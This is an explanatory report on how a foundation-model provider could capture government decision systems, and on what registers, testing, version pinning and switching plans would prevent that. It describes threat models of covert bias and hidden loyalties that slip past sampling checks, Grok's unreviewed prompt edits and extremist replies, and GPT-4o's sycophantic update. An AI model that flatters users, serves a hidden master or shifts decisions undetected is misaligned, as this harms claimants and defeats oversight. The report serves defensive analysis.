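# Can one AI provider capture the systems that govern a society, and what prevents it

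## What capture means and which parts of an AI system the provider controls

Public administrations have processed claims, taxes and permits by computer for decades. They have now begun to use large language models, which read and write ordinary text, for work that used to need an official's judgement, such as reviewing case files, applying the rules to them and drafting rulings. Many of these systems run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that supports many applications, and a few companies train the leading ones. A government that lets such a model prepare its decisions has to ask whether the company that provides it could steer those decisions, withhold them or take them over, and what would prevent that.

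In the usual arrangements, the provider already has the technical means to alter what a public system decides, and could do so for some time without anyone outside the company noticing. Any protection comes from what the government has arranged beforehand: tests that its own staff run, a copy of the model that the provider cannot alter, a second supplier who can take over quickly, and contracts and laws that secure all of these. None of these is enough alone. For example, an agency that can test the model but has no alternative to it can detect a problem but may be unable to fix it.

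### Capture, dependence, outage and fault

In this report, the provider is the company that trains or hosts the model that others build on. The public body is the ministry, agency, court or council whose decisions the AI system makes or prepares. Capture means that a provider can change the decisions of public systems for its own ends, and the public body cannot detect the change, undo it or leave the provider in time.

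Capture depends on what a provider is able to do, so a provider may hold a public body captive without ever having influenced one of its decisions. The first defence is detection, because a public body cannot reverse a change it has not seen. But a body that sees the change and can neither reverse it nor leave the provider is also captured. The minimum for safety is therefore detection plus a working way either to reverse the change or to leave.

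Dependence, which is more ordinary than capture, means that a public body cannot do a task without a particular provider, whether or not the provider abuses this. An agency with only one possible supplier is dependent, but it may be safe from capture if its staff check enough rulings to notice a shift and can restore the previous version of the model. An agency can also be open to capture without being dependent, if it could switch suppliers within a week but has no way of noticing that it should.

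An outage stops a service but doesn't bias its decisions. Claims pile up, and people notice within the hour. An outage is relevant to capture only when somebody can cause it deliberately or threaten to.

Unintended faults are harder to distinguish from capture. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* (2026) describes an inspector general's finding that 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters at the US Department of Veterans Affairs left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. Nothing in the account suggests intent, but a veteran harmed by a deliberate change of the same kind would have received the same letter. If anything reveals intent, it is the pattern of errors: who benefits from them and whether they disappear during testing.

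*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and systemic risks that no single actor planned. It places concentration of power in the systemic group but notes that the groups overlap. Capture falls into two of them, because it would be misuse by a company but requires dependence on that company, which usually grows out of many separate, sensible purchases. A rule that punishes bad intent would therefore apply only after the dependence is in place.

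### The layers of an agent

An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as databases, e-mail or code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the program that converts this output into actions, such as opening a file, and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold adds tools, memory and connections to other services. Who controls the result also depends on what lies below the model and above the scaffold.

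The bottom layer of an AI system is specialised chips in data centres, which a cloud company usually runs. Sometimes the cloud company is also the provider, as with Google and its Gemini models. Whoever runs the chips mostly controls whether the system runs at all, although an operator with full access to the machines could in principle replace the files on them.

The provider also controls the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. A public body that uses the model over the internet sends and receives text but never handles the weights, and the provider can retrain or replace the model. Version pinning, which requires the provider to keep serving a named, unchanging version instead of the newest one, limits this in principle, but a remote customer mostly has to trust that the provider is complying. A public body can avoid this remote control by running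 an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The model will still have whatever training put there, including any hidden loyalty, a trained disposition to serve a particular person or company that the model does not disclose.

The provider also runs software between the customer's request and the model's weights. Filters block or alter some requests and answers, and routing software sends each request to one of several models, for instance a cheaper one for cases that look easy. The provider can change either without renaming the product, so pinning a version does not by itself guarantee that the same claim will be treated the same way.

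The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation or task, and the people it affects usually do not see it. Anyone with access can edit it in minutes, in plain language. xAI's chatbot Grok changed its public answers in 2025 after such edits. Even a well-meant edit can change outcomes, because models react to small differences in wording, as Reid and colleagues note.

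The agent platform is the software and hosting in which agents are built and run, and it supplies the harness and much of the scaffold. Reid and colleagues name Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents as current examples, and note that an organisation can now buy agents without having technical expertise. They mention only briefly that the harness may contain the approval checkpoints that limit how far an agent acts alone. This deserves more emphasis, because governments routinely cite human sign-off as their main safeguard, and on a bought platform that sign-off is a setting in the supplier's software. The platform often also stores the logs that would show whether someone had skipped the sign-off.

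The public body works with its own material, such as eligibility rules, policy manuals and case files, only at the top layer. This layer can serve as a partial check on those beneath it. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* (2026) reports that the US Social Security Administration connected a language model to its policy documents so that each answer links to the rule behind it. An employee who follows the link can catch a wrong summary, but it is much harder to notice when the answer leaves out a relevant rule.

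The table adds one more party, the vendor: the company that sells the finished agent, often built on a model from someone else.

| Layer, from the bottom up | Who can change it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | The cloud company, sometimes also the provider | Everyone, if service stops; hardly anyone, if an operator swaps a file |
| Weights | The provider; the public body too, if it runs an open-weight model itself | Staff who rerun the same test cases before and after, though a hidden loyalty may escape them |
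| Filters and routing | The provider | Staff who count refusals and repeat tests often |
| System prompt | The provider and the vendor, each for its own part | The party that made the edit; claimants almost never |
| Agent platform | The platform company; the vendor and the public body within its settings | Administrators, if a tool or an approval step disappears |
| Own instructions and data | The public body, and any supplier's engineers with access | Its own staff, if they keep a record of edits |

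Everybody notices a change that stops the service, but changes that tilt decisions are harder to detect. They happen in the middle layers, where the public body can see the least, and they can pass for ordinary randomness. Brian Peltier, who heads AI at the Social Security Administration, told a conference that agents can do unexpected things and that agencies must keep sampling the agents' output in production, MeriTalk reports. An agency that doesn't do this has no baseline for detecting a deliberate shift.

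Scale makes the problem worse because agents started from one specification repeat the same flaw in every copy. Human caseworkers in an office differ in temperament, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Reid and colleagues find no analogue for the agents' kind of failure among independently minded employees. Correlated error is the tendency of different systems to be wrong on the same cases. It results from monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with the same origin.

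### How much a person still decides

A provider's hold on the lower layers matters less where an official really decides and more where the official only signs.

Nevada's unemployment appeals are an intermediate case. In early 2026, as the state prepared to launch a tool run by Google, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the tool goes through the documents and testimony from a hearing, checks state law and issues a ruling. The referee, the official who held the hearing, must then sign off. The tool can produce the ruling in five minutes, and the human review takes another ten to thirty. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, says that referees keep complete authority over the decision. The entry also claims that turnaround times had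 already fallen by up to 75 per cent, months before the tool went into use, so its figures need caution. Although referees formally decide, reviewing a finished ruling is a different job from working from the file, and Junggab Son, a computer scientist who reviewed the contract and security documents, warned that reviewers may trust the draft too much.

The contract also requires that state workers judge the tool's rulings correct at least nine times out of ten. A tool that scored 93 per cent could be deliberately biased in a way that lowered its score by two points and still pass. Other terms keep the data inside the continental United States and give the state control of the encryption keys. These terms determine who can read the files, but they don't specify who can change the model.

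Using AI to draft law is more ambitious. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Gemini. One employee recalled that the presenter at a demonstration for more than 100 staff said the model would do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing and staff would do the rest. Another came away thinking that the job would be to proofread. People would still scrutinise the rules at later stages. Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that an agency must normally publish its proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule in detail, and that courts can strike down a badly reasoned rule. These checks are better at catching careless drafting than bias. Google's parent company also owns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the department regulates vehicle safety.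 ProPublica reported no sign that Google has tried to exploit this, but a proofreader would see no error in a well-argued draft that happened to favour one kind of vehicle.

The best-known case in procurement is still mostly a plan. In September 2025 Albania made Diella, a chatbot that its information agency built with Microsoft and OpenAI technology, a "minister" with a role in public tenders. A year later, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in El País, reported that the head of the procurement agency described the project as still in development and that the government had named no person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Prime Minister Edi Rama wants AI to support every step of a tender while people keep making the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Prosecutors accuse managers of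 the information agency of rigging tenders, but there is no sign that they used Diella to do it. Such rigging would be corruption inside a public body, which is a different danger from capture by a provider, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in removing officials from government services. It aims to deliver half of all these services through AI agents within two years, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes an Abu Dhabi service that renews certain licences before the holder asks, with human oversight "where required", which presumably means that nobody reviews routine renewals.

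Even where staff decide every case, software may select which cases they see. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks benefit claims for review, while its staff decide what happens next. Whoever controls that model has considerable influence over which claimants come under suspicion, even without deciding the outcome of any case.

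### Three questions, and an invented country

For any of these systems, we can ask whether the public body can detect a change, undo it, and leave the provider in time. For example, suppose a country uses AI agents to decide 1,000,000 benefit claims a year. The ministry buys the agents from four vendors with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so the largest handles 400,000 claims. Now suppose the provider behind the largest vendor alters its model so that one claim in a hundred is decided differently, in whichever direction suits the provider.

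That makes 4,000 altered decisions a year, or about eleven of the roughly 1,100 made each day. Staff who recheck a hundred random decisions a week will come across one altered decision a week on average, and it will look like an ordinary mistake.

Suppose the ministry finds out after six months. If it has the right and the means to restore the old model, doing so corrects only future decisions. About 2,000 of the 200,000 decisions already made are wrong, and if staff cannot tell which, they must reopen them all. At Nevada's ten to thirty minutes per review, that would take between 33,000 and 100,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 20 to 60 people.

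A public body's ability to leave a provider depends on its switching time, which is how long it needs to move a task to another provider and reach the same quality. If switching takes nine months, another 300,000 claims will either go through the suspect system or wait. The other three vendors would have to grow by two thirds to absorb the work. The ministry's contracts name four vendors but don't say whose models they use, so switching vendors may leave the ministry with the same provider.

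## Listing which public decisions depend on which provider

A ministry that buys AI products from four vendors can't tell how much it depends on any one provider until it knows whose models those products use. Its purchasing records won't help much, because they list products and suppliers but not which decisions would change if a provider altered its model. The ministry needs a list of its decisions that shows which provider each one depends on.

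*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a method of this kind for British financial firms. A firm maps each AI component to the service that relies on it, rates how critical and how replaceable the component is, rehearses the fallback and adds up the results by provider. Shelby illustrates the method with stylised examples rather than a trial, so the paper doesn't prove that it works. Adapted to public decisions, the method has five steps.

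### The inventory, step by step

The inventory should start with the decisions a public body makes about people (grants, refusals, fines, inspections, rankings) rather than with its software licences. One ChatGPT licence may cover both a clerk who tidies e-mails and a caseworker who drafts benefit refusals, and only the caseworker's use belongs high on the list. For each decision, staff record whether a model makes it, drafts it or picks the cases that reach an official. The inventory then includes systems like the British one that selects benefit claims for review, as well as software that nobody bought as AI. Shelby points out that AI often arrives inside a purchased product, or through a team that adds it to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the register.

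The next step is to trace each decision to the model and cloud it depends on. The vendor should state in writing which model and version it uses, who trained it, whose data centres run it and whether some requests go to a second model. Product names don't reliably show which model is in use. The US Food and Drug Administration's chatbot Elsa used Claude, Anthropic's model, until the agency began moving it to Google's Gemini in 2026, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. A register that listed only "Elsa" would not have shown the change. Contractor names can make several providers look like one, because a single reseller may sell the products of many competing providers. Albania's procurement chatbot Diella would be listed under Microsoft and OpenAI, although a state agency built it. A "sovereign AI" programme needs the same tracing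 because it may still depend on foreign suppliers.

Whoever compiles the register should then weight each decision by the number of cases and the harm a wrong decision would cause. A simple scale gives 1 to an inconvenience, 10 to the loss of a month's income and 100 to the loss of a home, a child or one's liberty. These scores are judgements, so the register should keep them in a separate column where anyone who disagrees can change them and redo the calculation.

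The fourth step is to estimate how long switching would take. Staff have to buy the new service, rebuild the agents, adjust the instructions, run old cases through the new model until the results are as good as before, and retrain colleagues. The purchase alone can be slow. FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has allowed itself six months to arrange its next long-term AI contract. An estimate deserves little trust until someone has moved at least one small task to another model and timed it.

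The last step is to mark the decisions that have no human fallback. Shelby sorts AI components into three classes: substitutable, if another model could take over in acceptable time; degradable, if the service could fall back on a slower path such as manual work; and irreducible, if the service stops without the component. Many public bodies will want to classify a component as degradable on the grounds that staff can do the work by hand. Shelby rightly counts the manual path only if there are enough staff, they can still do the work without the model, and they practise it. At an hour per claim, the invented ministry would need about 600 caseworkers to decide its million claims by hand. If it has kept 60, they could decide about a tenth of the claims.

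In an invented example, a finished register might show that the first, second and fourth benefit vendors all depend on Provider A.

| Decision | Cases a year | Harm score | Model and cloud | Switching time | Human fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims, vendors 1, 2 and 4 | 800,000 | 10 | Provider A, cloud X | 9 months | For a tenth of claims |
| Benefit claims, vendor 3 | 200,000 | 10 | Provider B, cloud X | 9 months | The same 60 staff |
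| Child-protection referrals | 20,000 | 100 | Provider B, cloud X | 12 months | None |
| Parking permits | 900,000 | 1 | Provider C, cloud Y | 1 month | Counter staff |

Parking permits make up 47 per cent of the cases but only 7 per cent of the total once we multiply cases by harm. Child-protection referrals rise from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. They also have the longest switching time and no fallback, so the government should start with them, even though provider A has by far the largest share of the weighted total.

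Adding up the entries by provider can also reveal a dependence that no single entry shows. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses the same provider for a customer-service assistant, some internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but they would all fail or drift together.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index puts concentration into one number. Competition authorities use it to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. To calculate it, square each company's share and add up the squares:

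H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 with a single provider and 1/n with n providers of equal size, so 1/H gives the number of equal providers that would be just as concentrated. H is also the probability that two cases drawn at random went through the same provider.

The four benefit vendors have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, but the first, second and fourth resell provider A's model, so the true shares are 80 and 20 per cent. The index is then 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, equivalent to about one and a half equal suppliers. Treating the vendors as independent gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, equivalent to a little over three equal suppliers, which understates the concentration.

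The correction also changes the estimate of what a single provider could do. If provider A altered one claim in a hundred across all three vendors, it would change 8,000 decisions a year, twice as many as through the largest vendor alone. To leave provider A without waiting for its vendors to adopt other models, the ministry would need the third vendor to grow from 200,000 claims to a million.

The result depends on whether the index measures vendors, models or clouds. Both providers in the benefit system run in cloud X, so the index for clouds is 1. A government should calculate the index separately for each of these layers, and for each important service as well as for the whole country, because a national figure can look acceptable even when every asylum case goes through one model.

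A more serious gap is that the index misses small systems that everything else calls. Suppose all four vendors send scanned letters and medical reports to the same document reader, which turns them into short summaries. The reader decides no claims, so its share in the index is zero. Yet if it began to leave out a certain kind of medical finding, it could affect every one of the million claims. To catch this, the register has to record which systems call which others, and staff should count, for each provider, all the decisions that pass through any of its systems. These counts overlap and can add up to far more than 100 per cent, so they can't go into the index and should be listed beside it.

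The index also doesn't measure how long it would take to switch providers. A score of 0.68 with a tested two-week switch is safer than a score of 0.30 with no way to switch.

### OneGov: nearly free AI for the US government

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for federal agencies, and its OneGov programme has obtained AI tools at prices close to zero. GSA (2025) announced the first of these deals in August 2025, offering each agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. A GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the previous price was $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Anthropic also charged $1, Google charged $0.47 for Gemini, and GSA (2025) added xAI's Grok for $0.42 in September, so an agency could have bought all four for less than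 $3. The reseller's page, Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, lists Anthropic's federal offer as priced per organisation, although some press accounts give the price as $1 per user.

Most of these prices have now run out or soon will. In October 2026 GSA began a 27-month offer of OpenAI's models at half price, billed by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. The offer has no minimum order, and OpenAI has dropped its usual monthly fee of $15 per user. Anthropic followed at the end of October with a 40 per cent discount, also billed by the token (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its 47-cent price to 28 February 2027 (FedScoop, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

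GSA says roughly 3.5 million federal employees have access to AI through OneGov, a count that includes people who don't use the tools. Garland, a procurement lawyer writing for Federal News Network, notes that an earlier figure of 3.4 million already somewhat exceeded the estimated size of the whole federal workforce. Neither figure measures how many benefit rulings or permits now depend on each model.

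Programming access affects dependence more than the number of users does. An application programming interface, or API, lets an agency's own software send requests to a model, so the agency can put its own program between its staff and the models, send the same case to two providers and compare the answers. People who have only a chat window must copy and paste, and whatever they build stays inside the provider's product. Garland says that the first OneGov deals generally left out API access. Carahsoft's page lists "API" among the integrations of Claude for Enterprise, so there may have been exceptions, though connecting a chat product to other software isn't the same as direct access to the model. Anthropic's new discount covers its API, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026).

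Ask Sage, a small competitor that sells generative AI tools to government, tried to stop the deals by filing protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. It objected to the ChatGPT and Claude offers and then to Google's. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) lists the company's grounds, including security requirements, pricing rules, the avoidance of competition and the danger of lock-in.

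In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), its decision on the ChatGPT offer, GAO dismissed the protest on 18 December 2025 without ruling on the merits, so the lock-in argument remains undecided. GSA had made the offer by changing the price list in an existing contract with Carahsoft, and GAO does not normally review changes to existing contracts. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the contract's original scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can invoke it. Ask Sage did not qualify because it was only a supplier to Carahsoft, like OpenAI and several hundred other companies. GAO dismissed the protest over Claude in a parallel decision the same day. The decisions show that a rival selling through the same reseller may be unable to challenge a nearly free offer at GAO.

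### GenAI.mil: from one provider to three

The Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil shows how quickly staff can build on a single provider. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced the launch on 9 December 2025. Gemini for Government was the only model at launch, and the office promised others. By July 2026 the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

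In spring 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff make agents without writing code. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that staff made more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and ran them in about 1.1 million sessions. That is about eleven sessions per agent, so many were probably experiments. Anyone drawing up an inventory would still have to find out which agents now feed into a decision, and purchasing records wouldn't help because staff made the agents themselves.

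ChatGPT and Grok were added to the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026, nearly nine months after it launched, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Officials had also promised Claude, but it was missing because of a dispute over terms of use. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department would keep building an architecture that prevents lock-in to one vendor.

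Offering three models is better than offering one, but the list of available models does not show how much work each one does. The platform's concentration index was 1 on launch day, and it would still be above 0.8 if Gemini handled 90 per cent of the work and the other two models split the rest. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes Agent Designer as a tool inside Gemini, and the agents that staff built there will presumably stay until someone rebuilds them elsewhere.

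### Britain: adding up across institutions

Britain has gone further than most countries in treating reliance on the same suppliers as a shared risk, but only in finance. A November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Shelby cites, found that around three quarters of financial firms used AI and that foundation models accounted for about a sixth of the uses. Those figures are now two years old and probably too low.

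Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators have written joint rules for such suppliers, and Shelby reports that large AI and cloud companies are expected to be among them. The regime deals with a problem that no bank can solve alone, because a bank can list its own models but cannot see whether its competitors have chosen the same ones. Ministries and councils cannot see each other's choices either, so a central office needs to collect their registers and combine them.

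The British rules would need to cover accuracy as well as downtime to be useful against capture. They require firms to decide how long a service may be down, but Shelby objects that an AI service can be wrong all day without going down. Shelby would have firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed. A public body that has set such a limit has a reason to measure accuracy continuously, which it needs to do anyway to notice tampering.

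### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in builds up through ordinary, conscientious work. A caseworker notices that the model overlooks dates in scanned letters and fixes this by adding a sentence to the instructions. After a year the instructions contain dozens of these fixes, all written for one model's weaknesses. The text is easy to copy, but some of the fixes will be useless with another model and a few may do harm.

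Tests become biased in a similar way. Staff tend to collect the cases that the current system got wrong and adjust the system until it passes. They then test a rival model on the same cases, without giving it the same adjustments. If staff wrote the expected answers by correcting the current model's drafts, a rival may also lose points for an equally good answer in a different form. Both problems make the existing provider look better than it is and lengthen the estimated switching time. A fairer test uses a random sample of closed cases with answers that officials wrote without any model.

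Garland adds what an agency builds on the platform: models with extra training on the agency's own material, search indexes and custom agents. He compares these to car parts that fit only one chassis, because the agency owns them but cannot use them elsewhere. The comparison holds for agents and for specially trained versions of a closed model, but an agency can rebuild a search index if it still has the original documents, and it can move an open-weight model to other machines with the extra training intact. Garland also predicts that staff will grow attached to a chatbot that flatters them and will resist replacing it. That seems plausible, but he has no measurements to support it.

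HHS is the clearest real case so far, though an ambiguous one. The department gave its staff Claude in December 2025 under the $1 deal. In October 2026, as the deal was about to end, it announced that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition, saying that only Claude could meet its needs. Those needs were chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and some administrative controls, which most leading models offer. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that this looked like an admission of dependence, and later called the reasoning circular, since only Anthropic can supply Claude.

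But HHS had already managed without Claude once. Earlier in the year it switched the tool off during a government-wide ban, and David Timm, a lawyer who specialises in contract disputes, told FedScoop that the department had been able to "muddle through", presumably with other models. So HHS probably could have switched. It had known the end date for months and had already received a one-month extension, but it still had no competition ready. The award may also be small: if HHS chose the right legal procedure, it is worth less than $350,000. HHS lacked preparation more than technology, and a register that included switching times would have shown the problem in the spring.

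### Why cheap common tools may still be worth it

The argument for the OneGov deals is that agencies can't choose well among tools they have never used. GSA says that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that Geoffrey Sage of NASA's procurement office told an event that the deals had let his agency prove the tools' value. A GSA official said at the same event that some agencies had used the OneGov prices as leverage in negotiating their own contracts.

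GSA also claims savings of about $1.4 billion from the AI deals. If it measured these against list prices, the figure includes savings on licences that agencies would never have bought at full price. But the benefit of early experience doesn't depend on that figure. Critics also tend to overlook that a central office can test one widely used product far more thoroughly than fifty agencies could test fifty different ones.

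In *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, however, Edwards (2025) argued at the outset that the $1 deals would speed up adoption and concentrate power in a few companies. The Department of Veterans Affairs pays Microsoft $930 million a year after decades of renewals, and Garland fears that AI spending will follow the same path. The GSA official herself said that prices would "eventually increase". Wilkinson, citing the analyst firm Gartner, reports that billing by the token also makes costs hard to predict. Still, Microsoft needed about thirty years to reach that position, and several AI providers are currently competing for the same federal users.

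On balance, the cheap deals look worth taking, provided that agencies use them to keep several providers in use. Four tools were available for under $3, so the cost of licences was never the obstacle to comparing them. The new token deals make comparison even easier, at least where they include API access. These deals have no minimum order, so an agency can run a few hundred closed cases through a second provider's model, pay only for the tokens, and replace the guess in its switching-time column with a measurement.

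## How one change by a provider reaches every agent

In the invented ministry's register, three of the four benefit vendors depend on provider A. Together they handle 800,000 claims a year, which is the most that one change by provider A can affect. A change may affect only the provider's own products or reach every customer at once, depending on what the provider changes and how each vendor connects to the model.

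### Which agents each kind of change reaches

A provider's system prompt applies to everyone who uses the provider's own apps, and to agents on its platform if the platform adds its own instructions. A vendor that connects its software directly to the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so an edit to the chat app's prompt doesn't change that vendor's agents.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the model's developer writes the first instructions, the company that builds the application adds more, and each party sees only its own part. OpenAI's published rules rank messages from OpenAI above those from application developers. An API customer knows what its own prompt contains but can't be sure that the model isn't also receiving higher-ranked instructions.

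New weights usually reach more agents. When a provider retrains a model and serves it under the old product name, the new behaviour reaches the app, the platform and every API customer that requests the current version. But a provider may serve different weights in different products. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, notes that ChatGPT ran its own custom version of GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main chat model at the time.

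A filter change can affect even more agents, because the provider can put the same filter in front of every version of a model, including old ones. If provider A tightens a filter on drug-related text, its models might refuse to summarise medical reports that mention an overdose. Claims that depend on those reports would then stall at all three vendors on the same day.

Routing mainly affects customers who order a product and leave the choice of model to the provider. For them, a new routing rule can change how an agent handles some claims but not others. A change to the code around the model affects everyone who uses that code. For example, a fault in the platform's document reader affects the agents on the platform, but not those of a vendor that wrote its own reader.

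| Change | Provider's chat app | Agents on its platform | API, newest version | API, pinned version | Open-weight copy on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's system prompt | Yes | If the platform adds one | No, unless the provider adds a layer above the customer's | Same as newest version | No |
| New weights | Yes | Yes, unless the platform allows pinning | Yes | Only when the old version retires | No |
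| Filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the contract also fixes the filter | No |
| Routing | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No, if the provider keeps its word | No |
| Code around the model | Yes | Yes | Only the code that serves the model | Same as newest version | No |

Suppose the ministry's first vendor builds on provider A's platform, the second uses the API and always takes the newest version, and the fourth uses the API with a pinned version. An edit to the platform's prompt then reaches 400,000 claims a year, new weights reach 700,000, and a new filter reaches all 800,000. The register therefore needs another column to record how each vendor connects and whether it has pinned a version.

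### Version pinning and retirement dates

Every API request contains the name of a model. Neumann and colleagues, for instance, requested gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, whose names end in the date of a fixed version, and gemini-1.5-pro, whose name has no date. An undated name generally refers to whichever version the provider currently serves, so the same request can reach different weights in March and in April. A customer can pin a version by putting its dated name in every request.

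Pinning lasts only as long as the provider keeps the old version running. Old versions occupy chips that the provider would rather use for new ones, so it sets a retirement date, after which requests for the old version fail or go to a successor. The provider may give little or no notice. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported in May 2025 that researchers were objecting to the industry's habit of removing old models without telling users.

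A public body needs enough notice to test the successor before the old model is retired. If testing takes four months, six months' notice leaves two months to spare. With three months' notice, the ministry has to either run the new model for a month before it has finished testing it or stop deciding claims for that month. Retirement also undoes some of the separation that pinning creates, because every customer that pinned the same version has to leave it by the same day.

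Pinning a version also preserves its faults, but a change that arrives on a known date is much easier to examine than an unannounced one. Staff can run the same closed cases through the old and new versions while both are still available.

### Three changes to Grok

The best-documented changes to a chatbot's instructions involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and also replies on X, the social network xAI owns, when a user mentions @grok in a post.

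Platformer reports that in February 2025, users discovered an update to Grok's system prompt had briefly blocked it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and reversed the edit.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said in a statement, which Platformer reproduces, that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for the Grok bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI didn't say who made the change. For several hours Grok answered unrelated questions with passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One user had asked about a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and another about a baseball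 player. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern.

xAI restored the old prompt and made three promises. It would publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review (somebody had circumvented the existing review), and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. It did publish prompts: xAI's public code page offers those for its chat assistant and for the bot on X.

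The May edit may also have affected Grok's answers on other subjects. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suspects this was a side effect of the edit, because the altered prompt reportedly included a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives", but xAI didn't confirm this. Similarly, telling a benefits office's model to be sceptical of one clinic's certificates could make it harsher on certificates in general.

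Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on* (2025) reproduces xAI's account, in which a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought outdated instructions for Grok back into use. Grok then praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. They tested the instructions in different combinations and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one about matching the tone of the post and another about not being afraid to offend. Together, these lines had led Grok to echo any extremism already in a thread. xAI said that it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the new prompt.

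Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, attributes the behaviour instead to an instruction added over the preceding weekend. It said Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". xAI removed that line on 8 July. Both accounts could be partly right, but they are hard to reconcile from outside because, as Willison noticed, one of the lines xAI blamed doesn't appear in the history of its published prompts. Despite the promise made in May, outsiders could not see everything that was in use.

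xAI's statements on the May and July incidents mention only the bot on X. A public body that had built claims agents on Grok through the API, with its own prompt, would probably have seen no change. But if somebody had made a harmful change only to the API service, there would have been no crowd of X users to raise the alarm.

### GPT-4o: a change of weights

A few weeks before the May incident, OpenAI had withdrawn a bad update that changed a model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company refines a model by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened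 the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Editing the prompt was a quick way to partly fix a fault in the weights, but that speed also makes the prompt attractive to anyone who wants to cause harm.

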